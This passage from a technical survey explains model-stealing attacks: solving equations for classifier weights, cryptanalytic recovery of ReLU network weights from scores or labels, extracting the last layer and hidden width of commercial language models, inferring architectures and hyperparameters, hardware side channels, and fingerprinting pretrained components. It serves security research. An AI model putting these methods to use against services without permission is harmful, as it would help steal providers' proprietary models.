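| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | $w_1+\beta=2.498$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | $w_2+\beta=-0.498$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1=2.000$ and $w_2=-0.996$, with a bias of 0.498. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities to three decimals. If the service rounded them to one decimal, returning 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the same calculation would give weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41.

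With $d$ inputs there are $d+1$ unknowns, so the attacker needs $d+1$ queries, chosen so that none of the equations follows from the others. The attacker can send them all in one batch, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copy's probabilities differed from the victim's by less than one part in a billion. At the prices Google charged then, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a digit classifier in their own Amazon account and extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

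The attack depends on precise probabilities, but ordinary rounding does little to prevent it. In tests on classifiers with several categories, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. For two-category linear models, an attacker who sees only labels can search along lines for the points where the label changes and calculate the weights from those points. This took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as the attack that uses probabilities.

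The attacker also has to know which formula to solve, and Oliynyk and colleagues list a known architecture among the attack's requirements. Tramèr and colleagues partly got around this by trying several plausible formulas on the same answers and keeping the one that fit.

They extended the method to a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknowns. Its equations aren't linear, so they used an optimiser to search for weights that reproduced the victim's outputs. With 11,125 queries, the resulting network agreed with the victim on more than 99.9% of inputs. But this search in effect trains a surrogate with the victim's architecture, and its weights may differ from the victim's.

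### Finding where a neuron switches on

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recover the weights of networks with hidden layers by exploiting the shape of a common kind of neuron, the ReLU. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number $z$, and outputs $\max(z,0)$. It is off when $z$ is negative and on when $z$ is positive. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, so the graph of the output consists of straight segments joined at kinks. The inputs at the kinks are called critical points, and the attacker can locate them by repeatedly halving an interval whose two ends have different slopes.

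Suppose one neuron computes $z=2x_1-x_2+0.5$ and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The attacker finds a kink at $(0,\,0.5)$, where $z=0$, and measures the slopes on both sides. The neuron adds $3\times(2,-1)=(6,-3)$ to the slopes on the side where it is on and nothing on the other. All other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so subtracting one set of slopes from the other leaves $(6,-3)$ or $(-6,3)$, depending on the order. Either way, the first weight is −2 times the second. The position of the kink then gives the bias, up to the same unknown scale and sign. The attacker still needs to find the sign, but the scale doesn't matter.

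To find the sign, the attacker pushes $z$ slightly up and slightly down while holding the other neurons of the layer fixed. The output stays the same in the direction that switches the neuron off. Attackers usually have enough control over the layer to do this only if the layers get narrower from input to output. For other networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million for 20 neurons and $2^{256}$ for 256.

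Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. Deeper layers bring new difficulties:

- Kinks from all layers are mixed together. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron lead to the same weights, while those of deeper neurons lead to results that don't match, and the attacker discards them.
- On average, half the neurons of a layer are off at any given input, and the attacker can't learn the weights attached to them there. The full set of weights has to be pieced together from several critical points.
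- Errors grow. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third impossible to reconstruct, so the researchers refined each layer before going on to the next.

The largest network extracted in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and under an hour, and no weight was off by more than about $10^{-9}$. An earlier attack by Jagielski and four co-authors used about 1.2 million queries on a network of this size and left errors of up to 0.29. The deepest network extracted with the newer attack had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

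Neither this attack nor its successors involve training shadow models, because the attacker can use the formula to derive how a neuron's weights affect the output instead of learning it from examples. Chen and colleagues' criticism that earlier attacks rely on stronger assumptions does apply here. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the full output of a network that calculates with 64-bit precision.

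### Larger and deeper networks

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for an exponential search for signs. Their main technique, neuron wiggling, changes the input slightly in a direction that affects one chosen neuron much more than the others. The change gets through that neuron to the output only if the neuron is on. Other neurons blur the effect, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and decides the sign statistically. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of neurons.

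They tested this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Recovering each neuron's sign took about four minutes. Recovering the signs for all eight layers would take an estimated 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores, not counting the rest of the extraction. The few wrong signs all had low confidence, so an attacker would know to check them again. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 52.5% when the best models reached 99.5%.

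Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) later reported demonstrating the complete attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. They also found a new obstacle. If a neuron is always off when a neuron in the next layer switches, the critical points contain no information about the weight between them, even though that weight may affect the output at other inputs.

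### Recovering weights from labels alone

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov suggested that a service could stop their attack by returning only the label. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence from labels alone. They report that it takes several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but the time needed to find the signs still grew exponentially. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and four co-authors presented a polynomial-time version.

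These attacks look for bends in the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs labelled "dog" from inputs labelled "cat". In a ReLU network, this surface consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find points on the surface by narrowing the gap between two inputs with different labels, then measure the surface's direction on each side of a bend. Labels leave more of the model undetermined than scores do. For example, adding the same amount to every category's score doesn't change any labels.

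The polynomial-time result has two qualifications. In the experiments on trained networks, the researchers read the information for the sign step from inside the victim model, which a real attacker couldn't do. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also argues that the attack sometimes takes more than polynomial time. A neuron that is on for nearly every input rarely switches, so the attacker rarely finds one of its bends, and the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with depth.

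Ito and colleagues completed the attack in September 2026 using only labels. The earlier method for finding a neuron's sign walks along the decision boundary from each of 100 to 1,000 bends, which takes many more queries. Their method reuses bends the attacker already collected. A neuron influences the direction of the boundary only on the side where it is active, so the angle between the boundary and the neuron's weights varies more from bend to bend on that side. About 50 bends are usually enough to tell the two sides apart. Ito and colleagues also study how neurons in the next layer switch on and off, which lets them recover some of the weights that can't be found from critical points.

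The victims were classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the victims on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. These figures don't directly measure how often the copies match the victims on pictures of digits or clothes, but the recovered weights were also very close to the true ones.

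| Attack | What the attacker sees | Parameters | Hidden layers | Queries | Queries per parameter | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 100,480 | 1 | 3 million | 30 | Under 1 hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, signs only | Scores | 1,249,802 | 8 | 200 critical points per neuron | – | 32 minutes on 256 cores (estimate) |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 13,546 | 4 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 | 2 to 4 minutes, plus collecting bends |
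| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 14,090 | 6 | 106 billion | 7.5 million | About an hour, plus collecting bends |

The attacks in the last two rows use nearly all their queries to collect bends, and the running times don't include this step. At the tenth of a second per query that Tramèr and colleagues measured at Amazon, sending 5.3 billion queries one after another would take about 17 years. "Massive attack queries" is a fair description of attacks like these, but not of attacks on logistic regression, which need one query per parameter.

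Two other papers extend extraction to more kinds of models. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sorts bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster than before and extends the label-only attack to LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) attacks models whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

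Deep layers remain hard to recover even for an attacker with extensive access to the model. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to the victim's internal values and even its parameters. On their largest test network, it still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the neurons were ReLUs. It recovered between 51 and 57 when they were leaky ReLUs, which let a little of the signal through when they are off.

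Low numerical precision is another barrier. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small, simple networks, and don't work on the larger 16-bit image models it studies. These attacks depend on measuring tiny differences between outputs, and a 16-bit floating-point number has at most eleven significant bits. Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that their attack applies without modification to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. That may be true mathematically, but their analysis assumed unlimited precision.

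### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered exact information from commercial language models by targeting the last layer instead of the first. The attack uses the fact that a language model reduces everything it has computed about a text to a fairly short list of $h$ numbers before it chooses the next token, where $h$ is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to produce one score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, a public model, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

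A hypothetical model with four tokens and a hidden width of two shows why the scores reveal the width. Its last layer turns $(a,b)$ into the scores $(a,\;b,\;a+b,\;2a-b)$. One prompt produces the hidden numbers $(1,2)$ and the scores $(1,2,3,0)$, and another produces $(3,1)$ and the scores $(3,1,4,5)$. If a third prompt produces $(5,5)$, its scores are $(5,5,10,5)$, which is twice the first list of scores plus the second. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two lists, because only two hidden numbers vary.

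The attacker sends $n$ prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$, and puts the lists of scores side by side in a matrix $Q=WH$, where $H$ contains the hidden numbers for each prompt. The rank of $Q$, which is its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed $h$, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals $h$. Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For five of six public models, the method found the width to within one. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2, where it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

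The same calculation also recovers the last layer, but multiplied by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix $G$, so the attacker gets $WG$ instead of $W$. The attacker can't work out $G$ from the scores alone, because a model with the last layer $WG$ and suitably altered hidden numbers would produce the same scores. The method resembles an earlier one, covered in a later section, that solves for a private classifier on top of a known public model.

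Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could work out the scores of the whole vocabulary relative to one another by raising four tokens at a time into the top five. They ran the attack with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
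|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer differed from the real one by typically less than 0.0007 per weight, after allowing for the mixing. Despite the low prices, the number of queries reached tens of millions for these two models.

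Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They used nearly 6,000 full sets of output probabilities to estimate that the width of gpt-3.5-turbo was at most 4,600 to 4,650, and put the cost at under $1,000. Since widths are usually powers of two, they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate. They also guessed from the width that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, although width alone is weak evidence of how many layers a model has.

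After the researchers reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had suggested several defenses, such as adding noise to the scores or not letting customers adjust scores and see log-probabilities in the same query. Allowing both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues were less keen on restrictions, arguing that customers can use the same information to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model, and that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better one. The harm does seem small, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

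### How much of a modern model is out of reach

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond it, because the layers below aren't linear.

The ReLU attacks can't recover the rest. They find kinks by changing the input by tiny amounts, but the input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed that finely. Language models also typically use activation functions without sharp kinks, contain parts such as attention that these attacks can't handle, and return outputs of limited precision. The largest version of LLaMA in the 2024 experiments also had 65 billion parameters, about 52,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network whose signs Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered.

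## Inferring a model's architecture and training choices

Two networks can both recognise a handwritten 7 but assign different probabilities to its being a 1 or a 9. Such differences depend partly on the networks' layers, training methods and training images. Nobody has a formula for inferring attributes such as the optimiser from a network's answers, so Oh and colleagues trained their metamodel to learn the connection from thousands of digit classifiers whose attributes they knew.

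### How the metamodel works

Every digit classifier had two to four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by two to four fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Oh and colleagues varied the numbers of layers, the filter size, the activation function, and whether a network used max pooling (keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values) or dropout (switching off random neurons during training). They also varied the optimiser, the batch size and which part of the MNIST digit dataset each network was trained on. The other attributes were the number of parameters, the amount of training data and whether several networks were combined into an ensemble.

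They discarded networks that got fewer than 98% of validation digits right and sent the same 100 digits, in the same order, to the rest. Each answer consists of ten probabilities, so each network produces a list of 1,000 numbers. The metamodel treats this list as an image classifier treats pixels, and the network's attributes are the labels it learns to predict. In the simplest version, kennen-o, training looks for the metamodel weights $\theta$ that solve

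$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal F}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12}\mathcal L\Big(m_\theta^a\big([f(x^i)]_{i=1}^{n}\big),\,y^a\Big)\right].$$

Here $f$ is a network from the training collection $\mathcal F$, $x^1,\dots,x^n$ are the queries, $m_\theta^a$ is the metamodel's prediction for attribute $a$, and $y^a$ is the true value. The loss $\mathcal L$ is small when the metamodel assigns a high probability to the true value. To attack a victim model, the attacker sends it the same $n$ digits and feeds its outputs to the trained metamodel.

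The digits in kennen-o are a random selection, and a different selection changes the accuracy very little. A second version, kennen-i, searches for a single picture whose label gives an attribute away:

$$\min_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal F}\big[\mathcal L(f(x),y^a)\big].$$

For max pooling, the attacker adjusts the pixels until networks that use it tend to label the picture "1" and networks without it tend to label it "0". Each picture reveals one attribute, which can have at most ten values because there are only ten digits. The combined version, kennen-io, optimises 100 pictures together with a metamodel that interprets the answers. Its objective adds a minimisation over $x^1,\dots,x^n$ to the kennen-o objective. Adjusting the pixels requires access to the internals of the attacker's own networks, but the attacker still only needs to query the victim.

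### Results on digit classifiers

Oh and colleagues tested the metamodels on 1,000 networks that had played no part in their training.

| Method | What the victim returns | Average accuracy over 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 34.9% |
| kennen-o | Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| kennen-i | Most likely digit | 52.7% |
| kennen-o | Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| kennen-o | All digits, ranked | 69.7% |
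| kennen-o | Probabilities | 73.4% |
| kennen-io | Probabilities | 80.1% |

Labels for ordinary digits reveal very little, because every network in the collection is at least 98% accurate. Whichever optimiser the builders chose, nearly all of a network's labels for 100 such digits are correct. Networks differ more in which digit they rank as least likely, and asking for that raised the average by 15 points. The pictures made by kennen-i also avoid the problem, because they aren't digits and have no correct label for the networks to share. With one such picture per attribute, an attacker who saw only labels could detect max pooling in 94.8% of cases. An attacker who sees only labels can learn something, but much less than one who sees probabilities.

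Accuracy also varied widely between attributes. Kennen-o used probabilities to detect dropout in 94.6% of cases and to identify which of seven portions of the digit dataset the victim was trained on in 90.0%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It confused two layers with three more often than two with four, which suggests that the metamodel had learned something about depth itself.

For kennen-o, accuracy levelled off at about 500 queries but was still rising at 5,000 training networks. Chen and colleagues' complaint about earlier attacks therefore applies here in the opposite way from function stealing. A hundred queries is not a massive number, but the attack needs thousands of training networks, which are shadow models.

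### Victims unlike the training networks

A real victim may have attributes that none of the attacker's networks share. To simulate this, Oh and colleagues kept certain kinds of network out of the metamodel's training, used only those kinds as victims, and measured accuracy on the remaining attributes. They report how much of the metamodel's usual lead over guessing survived:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy on unfamiliar victims}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on familiar victims}-\text{chance}}\times 100\%.$$

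| Victims that the metamodel had not trained on | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| Four convolutional and four fully connected layers | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| A different optimiser | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| A different optimiser and a larger batch size | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Different digits from the same collection | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| More training data | 81.7% | 86.8% |

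So the attack tolerates a fair amount of ignorance about the victim, at least when both sides use digits from the same collection.

Training thousands of larger image classifiers was infeasible, so Oh and colleagues used 19 public ImageNet models from five architecture families (SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet). In each round, they set aside one model from each family as a victim and trained kennen-o on the other 14. Kennen-o identified the correct family in 90.4% of cases with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

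This is a strong result for 14 training models, and the attacker did not have to train any of them. But all 19 models had learned the same thousand categories from the same pictures. The dog-and-cat service returns two probabilities, so a metamodel built to take a thousand would not work on it. The attacker would need a new collection of two-category models and would probably have to train them.

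### When the training data is unknown

*DREAM* tested kennen on victims trained on different kinds of pictures. A metamodel trained on networks that classified cartoons predicted the attributes of a victim trained on the same cartoons with about 80% accuracy. For victims trained on photographs or sketches, accuracy fell to about 40%, which is about what guessing would give (39.8%). The test was small, with three victims that shared one architecture, but the result is plausible. A network trained on photographs gives different answers from one trained on cartoons even if every attribute is the same, and the metamodel can't separate the differences caused by the pictures from those caused by the attributes.

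*DREAM* assumes that the attacker knows the victim's categories, which a service normally reveals, and can collect pictures of them in several styles. The attacker trains a collection of networks on each style. A further network, the generator $G$, compresses a network's answers into 128 features. For each style $j$ there is also a discriminator $D^j$, which tries to recognise features that come from networks of that style. The generator tries to prevent this:

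$$\min_{G}\max_{D^j}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O^j}\big[\log D^j(G(x))\big]+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O^i}\big[\log\big(1-D^j(G(x))\big)\big],$$

where $O^j$ stands for the answers of networks trained on style $j$. If the generator succeeds, its features contain little information about the style, and a metamodel that predicts attributes from them should also work on a style it has never seen.

The researchers ran seven tests, three with picture styles and four with collections of handwritten digits. In each test, the victim networks were trained on a style or collection that the attacker's networks were not. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of kennen on the same mixture of networks, without the generator.

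| Victims' training data | kennen variant | *DREAM* |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.5% | 52.4% |
| Cartoons | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Sketches | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| MNIST digits | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| EMNIST digits | 50.1% | 56.9% |
| DIDA digits | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| USPS digits | 44.2% | 48.0% |

On average, *DREAM* scored 51.7%, a modest gain of five percentage points over the kennen variant and twelve over guessing. For photographs, cartoons and sketches, its lead over guessing was little more than a quarter of the lead kennen had when the training data was known.

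An attacker would get reliable answers about only a few attributes. On the EMNIST victims, *DREAM* detected batch normalisation, a technique for keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range, in 91.0% of cases. It got the number of convolutional layers right in only 44.5% of cases, compared with a third for guessing. In a harder test with ten possible layer counts, it was right 20.7% of the time. Training more networks doesn't seem to solve this, because accuracy didn't rise consistently as the number of networks for each style grew from 1,000 to 5,000.

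### Solving for a training setting

One kind of training choice can be calculated directly. Many learning algorithms minimise $L(w)+\lambda R(w)$, where $L$ measures the errors on the training data and $R$ penalises large weights $w$. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is a hyperparameter, which means that the builders choose it before training. They usually find a good value by training many models with different values, which takes a lot of computation. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate $\lambda$ from the finished model.

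Training stops at or near a minimum, where the slope of the whole expression is zero in every direction:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}=0 .$$

An attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the weights can work out both slopes, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only unknown. Suppose a model predicts $y=wx$ and its training data consists of two points, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. With no penalty, training would give $w=2$, which fits both points perfectly. With the penalty $\lambda w^2$, setting the slope to zero gives $\lambda=10/w-5$. If the finished model has $w=1.6$, then $\lambda$ must have been 1.25. A model with many weights gives one equation for each. They won't agree perfectly if training stopped slightly short of the minimum, so Wang and Gong take the value of $\lambda$ that fits them best by least squares:

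$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{a^{T}b}{a^{T}a},\qquad a=\frac{\partial R}{\partial w},\quad b=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

For regression models, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Rounding the weights weakened the attack, but even rounding to one decimal place left an error of only about one part in 1,000 for LASSO, a common regression method.

The attack needs no shadow models, but it does need the victim's training data, which an outsider rarely has. If the weights are secret, the attacker can first recover them with the equation-solving method of Tramèr and colleagues. Wang and Gong's attacker is instead a customer who uploads data to a service that trains models. The customer has the service find $\lambda$ on a small sample, uses the attack to calculate its value, and then trains on the full data with $\lambda$ fixed, which avoids paying for the long search. Wang and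 Gong tried this on Amazon Machine Learning and reported much lower costs without a loss of accuracy.

### Language models in 2026

Almost no one can train thousands of large language models to build a metamodel, so recent attacks on these models rely on public models or on known properties of the architecture. The 2024 attacks found the hidden width of OpenAI's models using score adjustments that providers have since restricted. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the service reveals only the log-probability of the token it produced. The paper's attack, NightVision, sends each of many prompts repeatedly with a high randomness setting, so that the model produces many different tokens. It then keeps a subset of the prompts and a set of tokens that appeared for all of them. The log-probabilities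 of these tokens form a matrix, and the attacker estimates the width from the number of independent directions in it, as in the earlier attacks.

NightVision estimates the number of layers from response times. With a very long prompt and a very short reply, the model spends most of its time reading the prompt, and that time is roughly

$$T\approx\beta\,L\,\ell^{2}d+\alpha,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt and $d$ the width. The attacker times public models of known size to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then solves for the victim's $L$. Any error in the width carries over. If the estimate of $d$ is 20% too low, $L$ comes out 25% too high. A standard formula for the sizes of the layers then turns $L$ and $d$ into a parameter count.

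On 32 public models with up to 30 billion parameters, the average error in the width was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of the number of layers and the parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even when the attack was given the true width. Finding the width typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues haven't tested the timing method across different serving environments, and a commercial provider's hardware and queues could easily distort it.

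Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from text alone, by asking it about obscure facts. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it must have stored the year to answer correctly, and storage takes parameters. Li asked 93 public models of known size about 1,300 such questions and found that accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The straight line through these results is in effect a metamodel that predicts size from a single input, the score.

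When Li left out each public model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. The 90% range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The method can also badly underestimate the size of a model that often declines to answer. By Li's line, a model's estimated size falls by a factor of more than four if it refuses an extra tenth of the questions it could have answered. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. For cautious models, the estimate is best read as a lower limit.

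### Reading the architecture from the hardware

Response time is a side channel, a physical by-product of a computation that reveals something about it. Most other side channels require more than black-box access, because the attacker has to get near the victim's hardware or run a program on it. But they can reveal the architecture much more precisely than the model's answers can.

*ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks services that use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that they ran a secret model correctly without revealing it. The attack uses an ordinary program running on the same processor as the service. The program fills part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share, with its own data. It waits while the service works on the proof, then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads mean that the service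 has pushed the data out of the cache. The pattern of slow reads over time depends on the size and type of each layer in the model. To interpret this pattern, Deng and colleagues trained the attack on recordings from models they knew.

The attack identified the types of operation with 98.6% accuracy and settings such as filter sizes with 93.2% accuracy. For ResNet-18, it recovered the complete sequence of operations and every connection between them in 83.3% of trials. It doesn't recover weights, because the amount of memory work depends on the layers' dimensions and hardly at all on the weights' values. Deng and colleagues also built a defence that makes similar layers look alike but increases running time by 53%.

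Physical access improves the results further. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed the fan and heat sink from a board carrying Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices, and measured its electromagnetic emissions. They compared the signal with those of possible layers, one layer at a time, and recovered layer settings with 99.91% accuracy. Because the attack generates its comparison signals as it proceeds, it also works on new architectures, which a metamodel would handle poorly.

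Some physical attacks also extract weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe close to the chip to extract parameters from the specialised units that perform most of the computation in modern graphics processors. They also detected a processor's emissions from a metre away through glass, but their evidence that language models leak information at a distance is only exploratory.

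### From architecture to weights

An attacker can't tell from a model's architecture alone which pretrained component it contains, or whether it contains one at all. Suppose the attacker learns every layer and connection of the ResNet18 that the dog-and-cat service runs. The company may have started from the public ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, from someone else's ResNet18 trained on medical scans or satellite images, or from random numbers. The layers are the same in all three cases, but the 11.2 million weights are different.

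Inferring every attribute of a network correctly would still leave many possible sets of weights. Before adding ensembles, Oh and colleagues had 18,144 possible combinations of attributes, and for each combination 1,000 possible random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. That makes about 18 million possible networks. A metamodel that got every attribute right would narrow them down to 1,000, all with different weights. More would remain if the experiment had allowed more seeds.

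The ImageNet test has the same limit by design. The victim was never among the 14 models used to train the metamodel, so a prediction of "ResNet" could only mean that the victim resembled the other ResNets. This can shorten a candidate set, but it doesn't identify a component, even if the set contains just one ResNet. A ResNet that the company trained from scratch would get the same prediction, although the correct answer would be "none".

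This limit comes from the labels that the metamodel learns to predict, and a victim's answers can contain more specific information. For example, kennen-o could usually identify which portion of the digits a victim had learned from, which shows that the particular training data affects the answers. For language models, Li compares the wrong answers that two models give to questions about obscure facts, and uses the overlap to distinguish models that share weights from models trained separately. An attacker could also train a metamodel to predict the pretrained component itself, by building many students on each candidate component and labelling each student with the component it was built on. This would identify the component, but it would require the shadow models that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

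Inferring a model's attributes from the identity of its pretrained component is much easier than the reverse. An attacker who knows that a service contains the public ImageNet version of ResNet18 can look up the architecture of the borrowed layers and usually much about how they were trained. The attacker still wouldn't know what the company did afterwards, such as which optimiser and batch size it chose for the new classifier, and a metamodel may be the only way to infer those attributes.

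## Identifying a pretrained component in an image service

To identify a pretrained component, the attacker tests whether the victim model uses the weights of any candidate on a list $T_1,\dots,T_N$. Let $F_i$ be the part of $T_i$ that turns a picture into features. The victim model computes $f(x)=C(F(x))$, where $F$ is the hidden feature extractor and $C$ is the classifier that the company trained on top of it. The attacker must find the $i$ for which $F=F_i$, or answer "none" if no candidate fits.

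Researchers have tested identification attacks much more thoroughly on victims whose component is on the list than on victims whose component isn't.

### Driving a teacher's features to zero

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, identified teachers with a picture that makes the teacher's features vanish. Suppose the dog-and-cat service leaves ResNet18 frozen and adds a single layer. Before the service converts its scores to probabilities, they are

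$$S(x)=W\,F(x)+b,$$

where $W$ contains the new layer's weights and $b$ its biases. The attacker has a public copy of ResNet18 and can adjust a picture's pixels until all 512 features are close to zero. For that picture, the service's scores depend only on $b$. Wang and colleagues expected the biases to be nearly equal, so that every category would get a similar probability. A picture made for a different teacher doesn't cancel ResNet18's features, and the service answers it with its usual confidence.

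They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, to measure how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0 if every category gets the same probability and approaches 1 if one category out of many gets all of it. For two categories with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $|2p-1|/2$, so probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give 0.02.

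The test used seven students, each built on a different teacher. Ordinary pictures gave coefficients between 0.648 and 0.999. Wang and colleagues then sent each student ten crafted pictures per candidate and averaged the coefficients. The average was at most 0.058 for the true teacher and at least 0.443 for any other, so their proposed cut-off of 0.1 separated the two groups completely. The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that have the same architecture but different weights.

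The researchers then built student models by following the transfer-learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and PyTorch, and correctly identified each student's teacher. The PyTorch tutorial's model distinguishes ants from bees, and its coefficient of 0.004 corresponds to probabilities of about 50.4% and 49.6%. For ethical reasons, they did not attack real customers' models.

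The method doesn't work with labels alone, because when the features are zero, the label only shows which category has the largest bias, not how close the others are. It also requires a student whose layers are all frozen except the last. Wang and colleagues tried it on a traffic-sign classifier with ten of 16 layers frozen and on a flower classifier with none frozen. The coefficients were above 0.839 for every candidate, so an attacker would have answered "none" for both classifiers, although both had started from public teachers. An answer of "none" can therefore mean either that the teacher isn't on the list or that the company changed it too much.

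### Matching two pictures inside one candidate

Chen and colleagues' attack needs only labels. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x$, perhaps of an aeroplane, and looks for a second picture $x'$ to which candidate $i$ gives the same features:

$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\;\lVert F_i(\tilde x)-F_i(x)\rVert_2\qquad\text{with every pixel value between 0 and 255.}$$

The search starts from a plain grey picture and takes 30,000 small steps. At each step, the attacker uses the candidate's public weights to calculate how every pixel affects the features. The result often looks like abstract noise. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers changes the features slightly, so Chen and colleagues check that the complete candidate model still gives both pictures the same label. If it doesn't, they make a new picture. The two pictures form a fingerprinting pair for that candidate.

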